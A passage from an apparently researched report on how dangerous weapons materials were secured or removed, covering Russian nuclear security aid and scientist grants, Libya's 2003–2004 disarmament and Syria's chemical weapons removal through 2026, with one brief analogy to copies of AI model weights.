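States report to the IAEA voluntarily and omit some cases. Zaitseva and Steinhausler, who used a separate database that includes unconfirmed public reports, counted 25 highly credible cases involving weapons-usable material, eight of which no state had officially reported to the agency. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2002) cites Stanford researchers who found that police around the world had seized 40 kilograms of Russian uranium and plutonium since 1991. The researchers thought this might be only 30 to 40 percent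 of what had been stolen, which would leave another 60 to 90 kilograms missing. The estimate is rough because nobody can observe undetected thefts, but it is large enough that the IAEA's short list is not very reassuring.

### Grants for weapons scientists

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. *From Crisis to Transition* (Gerber 2012) describes hunger strikes, scientists who went five months without pay, and a laboratory director who killed himself in 1996. In a survey that the Carnegie Endowment (2001) commissioned in five closed nuclear cities, 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month. Fourteen percent of the experts wanted to work abroad, and 6 percent were interested in moving "any place at all".

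The main response was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Russia and other governments established in 1992. The centre gave small research grants to individuals who had worked on weapons, according to Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999). Japan, Canada, Norway, Sweden and South Korea also contributed. A similar centre opened in Kyiv. The US Department of Energy ran its own programmes to create civilian jobs, including the Nuclear Cities Initiative of 1998, which looked for peaceful research and business opportunities in ten closed cities.

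For years, hardly anyone checked whether the grants made scientists less likely to sell their skills. Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at an American weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber wrote in PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* that they had seen no evidence the programmes were effective. So they surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied.

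The survey asked whether the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth said they would. Ball gave the figure as 21 percent in a 2004 lecture, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. The share was 12 percent among grant recipients and 25 percent among those who had never received a grant. Recipients were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing than others, but past work on weapons made no difference.

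Most scientists in the survey also said they felt a strong moral responsibility for how their research was used, and a majority favoured controls on weapons researchers working abroad. Sixty-one percent said Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work.

The survey can't establish Ball's conclusion that "the programs work". Scientists who win Western grants probably have better contacts and prospects in the West than those who don't, so they might have been less drawn to North Korea even without the grants. It would be fairer to compare them with scientists who applied and failed, but the 25 percent figure combines that small group with the much larger group that never applied. The survey also measured whether scientists would consider moving, which is far short of moving. The US State Department's science-centre programme paid for the survey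 to evaluate its own work, and grant recipients had some reason to give the answer their sponsors wanted.

The sample also left out the people who mattered most, the staff of the main nuclear weapons laboratories, because Russia's atomic ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. The Carnegie survey reached closed cities but did not test the effect of grants.

### Complaints about money and access

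Opponents of the original law had warned that American aid would free Russian money for new weapons. Aid for fences and alarms did so only if Russia would otherwise have bought them itself. In the 1990s Russia was not even paying its weapons scientists on time, so much of the security money probably bought things that it would have done without. The objection is stronger where the United States paid to scrap missiles that Russia had already promised to eliminate under START I. Former defence secretary William Perry defended the programme as "defense by other means". By 2012 the United States had set aside over $13 billion for all its threat reduction work in the former Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service.

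A GAO audit described by Bellona (2008) found problems with the job programmes. In the Department of Energy projects that GAO examined, about $10 million, or 40 percent of the pay, went to people with no experience of weapons of mass destruction. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money had helped them attract and keep younger scientists, who had never worked in the Soviet programmes. A civilian project does need some staff without a weapons background, and keeping young scientists at home might have had some value. But the department also claimed to have created 2,790 long-term private jobs, and when the auditors reviewed 48 projects, they could not confirm many of the jobs.

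Grants could also keep a weapons institute running. In Lincoln Daily News (2011), one critic of the Moscow centre argued that this support had probably undone whatever good the centre achieved. A defender answered that Russian military institutes posed little threat compared with Iran's or North Korea's programmes, and that Russia and the United States were "not on the verge of war". That reply has looked weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014. The defence offered by Adriaan van der Meer, who ran the centre, has held up better. He credited it with building a civilian research community almost from nothing in a country where 85 percent of scientists had worked in military laboratories.

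The United States and Russia quarreled constantly over access to Russian sites. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) attributed slow progress to Russia's refusal to open many of them. Russia had obvious reasons to keep foreigners out of places where it made warheads, but the Americans could not check what their money had bought without going inside. In 2007 the two countries still had no agreement on follow-up visits to 44 warhead sites.

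Russia also disliked the terms of its umbrella agreement, which protected American staff and contractors and left Russia with most of the liability for accidents. American officials considered these protections essential for working in Russia. Russia let the agreement expire in June 2013, and some of the work continued under a multilateral agreement, which the Congressional Research Service discusses in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

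### How the work in Russia ended

By then Russia was preparing to leave the Moscow science centre, and it completed its withdrawal in 2015. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* linked the decision to the declining political influence of Russian scientists, who had been the programme's natural allies.

The larger break came after Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States imposed sanctions. According to a paper from the Stanley Foundation, Moscow told Washington that most joint nuclear security projects in Russia would stop at the end of 2014. The United States had planned to keep helping Russia maintain the new systems until January 2018. Congress also largely banned the Department of Energy from funding new work in Russia, starting with the 2015 budget year.

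GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes what remained unfinished at the 25 Russian sites still in the programme when cooperation ended. The American teams estimated that they had completed 90 percent of the projects at one site, but less at others. One site still needed several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors. At another, Russia ended cooperation before signing contracts to move the guards closer to the material ($1 million) and update the alarm software ($300,000). The department's records were too patchy for the auditors to calculate how much of the whole programme had been finished.

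American teams had also rated how well each site could keep its security running without help. Between a 2010 audit and the final ratings, mostly from 2012–2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half. But many sites still had low scores in some areas, and some of the early cameras and monitoring equipment were already out of date.

Few Americans have visited the sites since, and Russia refused to let GAO interview its officials. Some of the officials and specialists GAO did interview believed Russia was paying enough for security, while others doubted it had made up for the American money. The outside experts worried most about theft by employees, because Russian managers preferred to spend on keeping intruders out. One noted that the security services had tightened control of the closed cities, which may have reduced the danger for now.

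Russia kept control of the material that was secured in place, and could stop the Americans from checking on it whenever relations soured. The uranium already diluted and the warheads already scrapped did not depend on continued access in the same way.

### How much did the programme prevent?

None of the 17 cases that the IAEA had confirmed by 2001 took place between 1996 and 1998. The upgrades were still at an early stage then, so they do not easily explain the lull on their own. The early work did concentrate on the worst gaps, so it may have achieved more than the number of upgraded buildings suggests. But thieves might also have found few real buyers, or the police and the IAEA might have missed more of the cases.

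The two warhead plants that Russia kept closed offer a rough comparison, because they got no American upgrades and yet no large theft from them is known. The lack of a known disaster is therefore poor evidence that the programme worked. The upgrades may still have helped elsewhere, since these two plants may have been better guarded from the start.

The upgrades very likely made theft harder in the buildings that received them. Someone trying to repeat the Luch theft would have had to get past a second person, a seal and an inventory. No one knows whether anyone would otherwise have stolen enough material for a bomb and found a buyer who could build one. But even a small reduction in the chance of a nuclear explosion in a city could justify the programme's cost, so its supporters did not need to show that this was likely.

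There is less evidence about the scientists. A few departures might have done little damage, because a government that hires one foreign physicist still lacks the rest of a bomb programme, but a single specialist could help with a difficult step. One suspected case is Danilenko, a scientist who spent three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute. He denies helping Iran's nuclear programme and says his work at the institute had no connection with weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

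The Americans could fly uranium out of Kazakhstan, but they could not remove a physicist's knowledge. They could only pay the physicist to do other work, and had to keep paying for as long as the knowledge was useful. Grants did not take up all of a scientist's time, and 58 percent of the experts in the Carnegie survey had second jobs. Scientists could also pass on what they knew without leaving home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that Russian institutions were increasingly training foreigners in skills relevant to weapons. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds, but its students had already learned some of what it taught.

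## How was Libya's weapons programme removed in 2003–2004?

Libya bought most of its nuclear programme from abroad and had few people who understood it, so its expertise was far less of a concern than Russia's. On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. About three months later, most of the nuclear equipment had left the country. A good part of the chemicals were still in Libya when civil war broke out in 2011, and disposing of them took until 2017.

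### What Libya had bought

Libya's main supplier was a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008) reports that Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuges in January 1984. The Libyans turned him down because they lacked the staff and industry to use them. They made a deal with him around 1990, but the UN imposed an embargo in 1992 and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. They tried again in 1995, and in 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more.

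Libya then ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a more advanced model and later doubled the order. The network drew on suppliers in 13 countries to fill the order. It also delivered about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and documents on how to design and build a bomb.

Libya got very little of this to work. Its engineers first ran a single centrifuge successfully in October 2000, more than 16 years after Khan's first offer. They began to build three small cascades, or linked sets of centrifuges, but never put uranium into them. Parts for the 10,000 advanced machines began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but without any rotors, the spinning parts, which are among the hardest to make.

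Salama's *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* estimates that making enough uranium for one bomb would take about six tons of gas and 750 centrifuges running for a year. At that rate, 10,000 working centrifuges could have supplied about 13 bombs a year. But Libya had only a third of the gas it needed for one bomb and no plant to make more. The IAEA found no sign of work on the weapon itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program*, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, thought Libya was several years from having a bomb.

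The chemical programme had got further. Libya had about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, an oily liquid that burns the skin and lungs, 3,563 empty bombs designed to carry it, and more than 1,000 tons of precursors, the ingredients for chemical weapons. Its chemists had made small amounts of nerve agent in the laboratory but could not produce it at scale. The missiles included five North Korean Scud-Cs, with a range of 800 kilometres, and hundreds of shorter-range Scud-Bs.

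### Why Gaddafi agreed

In March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq, Libya told British intelligence that it wanted to settle the question of its weapons. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official in the Bush administration, argued that the fall of the Taliban and Saddam Hussein had made it more urgent for Gaddafi to get off Washington's list of enemies. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham made a similar argument. Gaddafi reportedly told the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, that he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid.

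Martin Indyk, an official in the Clinton administration, disagreed. He said that Libya had already offered in May 1999 to give up its weapons, when sanctions were keeping it from buying the technology it needed to pump more oil. The administration did not pursue the offer. It was more concerned with the Lockerbie bombing, the 1988 attack on an American airliner that killed 270 people, and it didn't regard Libya's weapons as an urgent threat. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, also credited six or seven years of diplomacy.

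Indyk's account makes it hard to argue that the Iraq war first gave Gaddafi the idea of disarming. But Libya placed its large centrifuge order and acquired the bomb documents after 1999, so he had evidently not decided to do it. He may have been keeping both options open.

Sanctions still gave Gaddafi a reason to settle in 2003. The UN lifted its sanctions that September, after Libya accepted responsibility for Lockerbie and agreed to pay the victims' families up to $2.7 billion. The Washington Institute's *Libya's WMD Renunciation* points out that the American sanctions were therefore the ones that mattered in December. Washington had made clear that it would not lift them until Libya dealt with its weapons. Cirincione and Prasad (2004), in *One Year Later in Libya*, think Gaddafi wanted Western contracts and markets more than he wanted the weapons. They accept that the American troops in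 the region had an effect, but doubt that he expected an invasion. An analysis from the Stimson Center puts more weight on a change in the regime's own priorities, which no longer included nuclear weapons.

The talks had made little progress by late September, when the American occupation of Iraq was running into trouble and Gaddafi seemed to be losing interest. In early October, the United States and its allies diverted the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, to an Italian port. Inspectors found thousands of centrifuge parts in containers labelled as used machinery. American officials showed the Libyans photographs of the parts and gave them a recording of a phone call between Khan and the head of their nuclear programme. Less than two weeks later, American and British experts made their first visit to weapons sites in Libya.

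A State Department spokesperson suggested that the interception had influenced the decision. A senior American intelligence official thought it had not triggered the decision, since the talks had already been going on for months. Both could be right. Sanctions best explain Gaddafi's long-standing interest in a deal, and the war probably helps explain why he approached the British when he did. The interception best fits the timing of the first inspections, although the Lockerbie settlement had also cleared the way only weeks before. Saddam's capture on 13 December came too late to explain much, because the experts had already finished their second visit.

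### Taking the equipment away

On 8 January 2004, officials from Libya, the United States and Britain met in London and agreed on a checklist of items to remove first. The first American and British team arrived in Libya ten days later. Libya limited each team to 15 people and drove them in government cars, but it let them see any site they asked for.

Accounts differ on the date of the first flight, probably because there were two. The most direct evidence is the *Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter* (2004). DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state coordinating the work, testified to the US Senate a month later. Libya handed over the bomb designs on 20 January, and State Department staff flew them out on a chartered plane on 22 January. A second flight brought the main cargo to Knoxville, Tennessee, on 26 January. Two IAEA officials, both from states with nuclear weapons, sealed the designs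 before the designs left Libya. The agency presumably chose these officials so that checking the designs would not spread the knowledge further.

*A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey 2014) describes the second flight. An American C-17 with its markings painted over landed at a former US air base near Tripoli late on the evening of 25 January. Ground crews spent almost five hours loading about 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of documents and equipment, including the uranium hexafluoride, centrifuge parts and the guidance systems of the five Scud-Cs.

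Most of the equipment was still in Libya. In early March the team's leader, Donald Mahley, had eight days to load the rest of the priority items onto an American cargo ship. Only 10 of the 55 truckloads had arrived after three days, so he complained to Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence. That night the Libyans closed the roads between the depots and the docks to civilian traffic, and the other trucks arrived in time. The ship carried about 1,000 tons, including the Scud-Cs and their launchers. The Americans also arranged for Russia to take back more than 15 kilograms of highly enriched reactor fuel, not enough for a bomb.

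That March, Abraham displayed some of the equipment in Tennessee, and officials spoke of more than 4,000 centrifuges. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, objected that these were only casings and doubted that more than two had rotors. According to Salama, the achievement was significant, but the administration exaggerated it.

A small State Department fund paid for much of the operation and had spent only about $2.5 million by late February. The fund could legally spend money despite the sanctions on Libya, which would otherwise have blocked much of the spending. The first Nunn-Lugar money had taken far longer to reach Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

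The chemical weapons stayed in Libya. In October 2003 the Libyans had disclosed 1,500 empty bombs to the visiting experts. Four months later they showed the experts more than 2,800 on a desert farm, and later another 742 in a garage belonging to the head of the weapons programmes. They explained that in October they had not yet believed Gaddafi would go through with disarmament. Workers crushed the bombs with bulldozers. The mustard agent was in leaking plastic jugs at a padlocked but unguarded site on the outskirts of Tripoli, so Mahley persuaded the Libyans to move it to a bunker in the desert.

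The United States eased its sanctions as the work progressed. The stages below come from *Completion of Verification Work in Libya* (DeSutter, 2004).

| Stage | What happened in Libya | What the United States did next |
|---|---|---|
| First | Removal of bomb designs, uranium gas, key centrifuges and missile parts | Lifted the travel ban and let oil companies and other firms with old holdings negotiate their return |
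| Second | Removal of most remaining nuclear equipment and the Scud-Cs; destruction of the empty bombs | Allowed most trade and investment and opened a liaison office |
| Third | Interviews with scientists and officials to check for anything hidden | Ended the remaining economic sanctions, allowed flights and released more than $1 billion in frozen assets |

The last team left on 20 September 2004. DeSutter told Congress that the United States had never promised specific rewards, only that it would respond to good faith with good faith. Libya was still on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, and by November Gaddafi was complaining that he had received too little. His overthrow in 2011 gave other rulers a reason to distrust such bargains.

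### Checking Libya's account

The IAEA did not know that Libya had an enrichment programme until Libya disclosed it, although American intelligence had seen signs of one since the late 1990s. In March 2004 the agency's board found that Libya had broken its obligations, but ElBaradei (2004) reported the finding to the UN Security Council for information only, along with the board's praise for Libya's cooperation.

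Inspectors spent the next four years reconstructing the programme's history. They interviewed members of the Khan network and checked payments and shipping records. They also tested centrifuge parts from Pakistan to find out whether traces of enriched uranium in Libya had come in on imported equipment, as the Libyans claimed. In early 2007 members of the network revealed that Libya had dealt with Khan before 1995, which it had left out of its original account. Libya then supplied the details.

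The agency closed the outstanding issues in its 2008 report, but used cautious language. It called a Libyan claim "consistent" with its findings when it had enough evidence to confirm the claim, and "not inconsistent" when it lacked that evidence but nothing credible contradicted the claim. It used "not inconsistent" for Libya's statement that it had never worked on a bomb design and for Libya's account of its early centrifuge work.

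The inspectors also found that members of the Khan network had kept much of their sensitive information, including weapon designs, in electronic form. The United States could put Libya's documents under seal, but this did not secure the other copies. Securing one copy of an AI model's weights would likewise leave any other copies unsecured.

### What stayed behind

Libya had to destroy its mustard agent under the Chemical Weapons Convention and asked for American help. In December 2006 it signed a contract for an incinerator, and the United States offered to pay $45 million of the estimated $65 million cost. Libya pulled out of the contract six months later, citing its terms. American officials suspected other motives, including Gaddafi's annoyance that North Korea had got a better deal for closing its nuclear facilities.

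In November 2009 Libya halted a shipment to Russia of about 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel. American diplomatic cables later published by WikiLeaks describe the fuel sitting in seven casks at a poorly guarded site. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the ambassador that Libya was unhappy with what it had received for disarming. The fuel left in December.

Libya started destroying its bulk mustard agent only in October 2010. When the destruction plant broke down in February 2011, Libya had destroyed 54 percent of the mustard and about 40 percent of the precursors (OPCW 2012). The uprising against Gaddafi began the same month. At the pace of those four months, Libya could have finished before the war if it had started earlier in 2010. Instead, roughly 11 tonnes of declared mustard remained in the desert.

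After Gaddafi fell, the new government found mustard agent and artillery shells he had never declared. The shells were already loaded with mustard, unlike the bombs Libya had crushed in 2004, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014). Horner's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* reports that the finds raised the known total of mustard from 24.7 to 26.3 tonnes. DeSutter had told Congress in 2004 that the United States had verified Libya's disarmament "with reasonable certainty". The undeclared stock was small, but it included the only chemical munitions Gaddafi's forces could have fired without filling them first. No one has confirmed that they used any. Germany, Canada and the United States helped the new government restart destruction in 2013, and Libya destroyed the last of the mustard in January 2014.

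Hundreds of tonnes of precursors remained in Libya, where rival governments and Islamic State were now fighting for territory. A Danish ship took them out of the port of Misrata at Libya's request. The OPCW's *Libya's Remaining Chemical Weapon Precursors Successfully Removed* (2016) dates the removal to 27 August 2016. DW cites a Danish figure of 500 tons. Libya Herald's *Last chemical weapons out of the country* (2016) reported that a coalition of local forces appeared to have guarded the operation. A German plant finished destroying the chemicals in November 2017.

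Libya also kept more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate, a processed ore that it had bought from Niger between 1978 and 1981. It would need conversion into gas and then enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb, so it was a low priority. In March 2023, IAEA inspectors found ten drums missing from a site outside the government's control. They had planned to visit the year before but postponed because of poor security, according to Reuters' *Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member States*. Forces loyal to the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar soon said they had found the drums nearby. Inspectors went back and saw the material being returned to the store, but the Associated Press (2023) reported that a "relatively small amount" was still missing.

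### Libya and the six conditions

| Condition | Nuclear programme | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can find and count it | Only with Libya's help | Partly; Libya hid some |
| Hard to copy or replace | Equipment yes, bomb designs no | Fairly hard, since Libya relied on imports |
| A custodian who consents and has control | Yes | Yes until 2011, then only at times |
| Somewhere safe to go | Yes, the United States and Russia | Yes for the precursors, but only in 2016 |
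| Inspectors can check for remnants | Mostly | Partly; they missed the loaded shells |
| A funded body to deal with it | Yes | Yes, after years of delay |

Gaddafi's consent was the most important condition. Junior officials were often afraid to open a site or release a document without permission, so Mahley set up a committee with a few Libyans who had personal ties to Gaddafi and could overrule those officials. This works only while officials still obey the ruler.

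The main nuclear removal took place about seven years before the uprising, when Gaddafi, like Ukraine's leaders, could still expect to enjoy the rewards. Once the war began, destruction of the mustard agent stopped for about two years, and foreign experts could not resume it until there was a new government. The removal of the precursors in 2016 came closer to an operation in a collapsed state, but the authorities had asked for it and had no use for the chemicals.

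## How were Syria's chemical weapons removed during a civil war, and what was missed?

Syria began destroying its chemical weapons two and a half years into its civil war, whereas Libya had stopped destroying its own when civil war broke out there. Facing a threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in autumn 2013. By the following June, ships had carried most of them abroad and Syria had destroyed the rest.

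Syria's declaration left out part of its chemical weapons programme. Assad's air force dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. In May 2026, after he had lost power, inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that he had never declared.

### From Ghouta to Resolution 2118

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus, killing an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The Syrian government denied involvement and blamed rebels. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes, and L'Orient Today reports that Syria agreed to hand over its chemical weapons to avert the strikes, under pressure from Washington and Moscow. Russia was Assad's main foreign backer, so he could not easily reject a plan it had helped to write.

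Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council, the group of member states that supervises its work, turned the framework Russia and the United States had agreed on into a decision with deadlines. The UN Security Council endorsed the decision the same day in Resolution 2118. The vote was unanimous, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*.

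Syria had nine months to eliminate the whole programme. Libya still had mustard agent to destroy almost ten years after its own announcement.

The first deadline for destruction, 1 November 2013, covered the equipment for making chemical weapons, mixing their ingredients and filling munitions. With that equipment disabled, the government could not easily add to its stockpile while the chemicals waited for transport.

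The OPCW had no established system for supporting staff in a war zone, and everyone who went was a volunteer. A first team of 19 arrived on 1 October, and later that month the OPCW and the UN formed a Joint Mission to run the operation. At Syria's request, some of the team helped officials prepare their declaration. Syria submitted it on 23 October, four days early, and disabled the equipment on time.

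On 18 November Syria reported that it had also destroyed all its empty chemical munitions. Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of just over 60 percent by then and confirmed the rest by the end of December. On 21 November Syria amended its declaration and raised the total number of munitions to about 1,260.

### Getting the chemicals to the coast

Destroying the chemicals was harder than destroying the equipment, because it takes an industrial plant and months of work. In November the Executive Council decided that most of the chemicals should leave the country. The plan was for trucks to take them from 12 storage sites to the Mediterranean port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships would pick them up. An American ship would neutralise the most dangerous ones, known as Priority 1 chemicals, at sea. The others would go to commercial waste plants.

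Russia, the United States and China provided packaging and transport equipment, and the OPCW trained Syrian officials in Beirut to repack the chemicals. Syria did the packing and driving itself. The first convoy reached Latakia on 7 January 2014, and two further shipments, both small, had arrived by 10 February.

Syria then proposed to finish at the end of May. The OPCW's planners thought it could finish by 31 March, and Syria responded by offering 13 April. By 27 March, 49 percent of the chemicals bound for other countries had left, but only about 35 percent of the most dangerous ones. Fighting halted the convoys for a time, but they resumed on 4 April, and 92 percent of the chemicals had left by 25 April.

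Syria had therefore shipped about as much in those four weeks as in the previous eleven. This suggests the government could have moved faster in the winter if it had wanted to. The fighting caused some of the delay, but it can't explain why Syria initially asked for two months more than the planners thought necessary.

The remaining 8 percent was at a single site the government said it could not reach. No convoys left in the month to 23 May. In mid-May the government flew packing material to one of its sites by chartered aircraft, probably because the roads were unsafe. The Norwegian ship, the *Taiko*, left on 5 June without the last of its cargo. The twentieth and final convoy reached Latakia on 22–23 June, and the Danish ship, the *Ark Futura*, took the chemicals away. They included hydrogen fluoride that a plant in Texas was supposed to destroy, but it went to Britain instead because the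 *Taiko* had already left for Finland and Texas.

### Neutralising them at sea

On 2 July the *Ark Futura* docked at Gioia Tauro in southern Italy to transfer the most dangerous chemicals to the *Cape Ray*, an American cargo ship. The chemicals were mustard agent and a sarin precursor called DF. The transfer took less than 48 hours, and OPCW inspectors watched to make sure nothing went missing.

The *Cape Ray* carried a portable hydrolysis plant. Hydrolysis breaks down a chemical by reacting it with water, and leaves a liquid waste that is much less toxic but still needs treatment. The crew neutralised the mustard agent and 581 tonnes of DF in international waters between 9 July and 18 August. A German plant treated the waste from the mustard agent. Commercial plants in Finland, Britain and the United States dealt with the other waste and chemicals.

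Environmental groups around the Mediterranean objected to the work at sea. In his 2015 review of the mission for the OPCW, the consultant Ralf Trapp wrote that governments and OPCW staff were slow to answer these groups and left room for speculation.

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the programme | 27 October 2013 | Submitted on 23 October 2013; amended at least four times by July 2014 |
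| Disable production, mixing and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | Done on 1 November 2013 |
| Destroy the most dangerous chemicals | 31 March 2014 | Done on 18 August 2014 |
| Eliminate everything Syria had declared | 30 June 2014 | Last chemicals shipped on 23 June 2014; 97.6 percent destroyed by late September; work on production sites still under way in December 2015 |

The production sites took longest. By July 2014 Syria had destroyed 14 of them, but seven aircraft hangars and five underground structures remained. Russia, the United States and Syria spent months discussing how to destroy these 12 sites. Engineers planned to use explosives and mechanical demolition on some of the hangars. They closed off the tunnels and installed remote sensors that would show if anyone reopened them. The OPCW has since confirmed the destruction of all 27 production sites that Assad's government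 eventually declared.

### Who guarded, paid and checked

Syria was responsible for the chemicals until they reached the cargo ships. The mission therefore relied on the government suspected of the Ghouta attack, but no one else could have brought the convoys through territory that government controlled. Naval vessels from China, Russia, Britain and other countries then escorted the ships. The OPCW kept as few people in Syria as possible and sent in teams only when it needed them.

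The Executive Council accepted that Syria could not pay to destroy its chemicals. Foreign donors paid instead, and the main destruction fund had received just over €50 million by September 2015. That total does not include the *Cape Ray*, which the United States provided, or the work that Germany and Britain paid for at their own plants.

Some sites were too dangerous for inspectors to reach, so they relied on sealed video cameras there that recorded their position by GPS. At Latakia they checked a random selection of containers with a portable instrument that identifies chemicals by how they scatter light. Full laboratory analysis had to wait until the chemicals had left Syria.

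The OPCW compared the inventories from the storage sites with records of loading, unloading and destruction. Trapp's review concludes with confidence that no one diverted any of the declared chemicals. The OPCW commissioned the review, and Trapp relied heavily on interviews with OPCW staff, so it may be generous about the organisation's performance. The conclusion still seems sound, because people in several countries handled the same cargo and their records matched. But those records covered only the chemicals Syria had declared.

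### What Syria left out

The OPCW's routine work was to check that what a state had declared was true, which is a poor way to find what the state has hidden. It did not begin systematic work on the gaps in Syria's declaration until April 2014, when it sent the first experts of what became the Declaration Assessment Team. Trapp accepts that the team should ideally have started at the beginning, but says that circumstances demanded other priorities. Removing the declared chemicals first was reasonable, because someone might have used or captured them while they were still in Syria. But by the time the team started work, most of those chemicals had left the country and the threat of air strikes had faded.

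Syria kept changing its account of its chemical weapons. In June 2014 inspectors tested two items that Syria called abandoned chemical weapons and found sarin in them. In July Syria declared a site for producing ricin, a poison, in an area that the government no longer controlled.

The OPCW gradually drew up a list of 26 unresolved issues. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May, says only seven had been settled. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria had not declared or not accounted for.

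Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons. In March 2017 jets dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah, and in April they dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun, according to Army Times. In April 2018 there was a chlorine attack on Douma. The United States responded to the Khan Shaykhun and Douma attacks with air strikes.

Removing the stockpile could not have prevented the chlorine attacks, because chlorine has many civilian uses, including water treatment, and the Convention bans it only as a weapon. Sarin has no civilian uses, so the sarin attacks are much stronger evidence that Syria had kept part of its programme or rebuilt it.

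In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had and resolve the other outstanding issues. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, notes that Assad's government did none of this and refused to cooperate with the OPCW's investigators. In April 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. It was the first time a state had lost its vote in the OPCW, but the penalty was mild for a government that had survived ten years of war and sanctions.

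The discoveries of May 2026 make it hard to argue that the inspectors' doubts were baseless. Russia has long argued that the OPCW kept the issue open for political reasons, and at a Security Council meeting in September 2026 its representative again blamed the organisation's staff for more than ten years of delay.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites that month to keep the weapons from extremists, and the new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised to help the OPCW find whatever was left.

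Syria declared 26 locations in 2013, according to the Associated Press (2026). The OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in its chemical weapons program. OPCW teams started visiting sites in March 2025 and had seen more than 20 by May 2026. At that rate they would need another five or six years to see the rest, although they are visiting the most important ones first and some may turn out to be irrelevant.

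Inspectors found signs of hidden weapons fairly early. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* mentioned evidence of a nerve agent at an undeclared site. Inspectors had also taken samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in those samples. Further samples from the same barrels contained a second agent.

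Syrian officials gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more in March, which held over 7,500 pages. By June the total was more than 60,000 pages, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Inspectors have also interviewed former staff of the chemical weapons programme. They had far less access to such evidence while Assad was in power, and they may learn more from it than they would have from another round of visits to declared sites.

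But the new government does not have full control of the country or the weapons. In early 2026 the army began investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo that the OPCW already knew about. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center told Army Times that former officials might still have access to materials and could profit by selling them to groups such as Hezbollah or Islamic State. At least 150 Islamic State fighters escaped from detention during the government's offensive against Kurdish-led forces. No one has shown that the missing cylinders reached any of these groups.

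War elsewhere in the region also interrupted the search. The OPCW withdrew its staff on 17 March 2026, less than three weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The staff returned once security had improved, and in early May they visited several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

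The bombs were the type Assad's air force had used on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets matched those from Ghouta. These matches tie the hidden stock to known attacks more closely than any earlier inspection evidence. In the Security Council, Britain called the finds further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. France thought inspectors were only beginning to discover how much he had hidden.

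Syria declared the finds in June. *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the Security Council's 3 September meeting, lists another production site, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In July the OPCW's Executive Council approved a plan to destroy the munitions and restored Syria's rights.

In August, inspectors confirmed that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed, the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of chemical munitions from Syria. Syria's envoy did not announce that destruction had begun until 3 September. The 42 bombs were empty, so destroying them took only machinery. The newly declared chemical was still in storage at the time and will need more complicated treatment.

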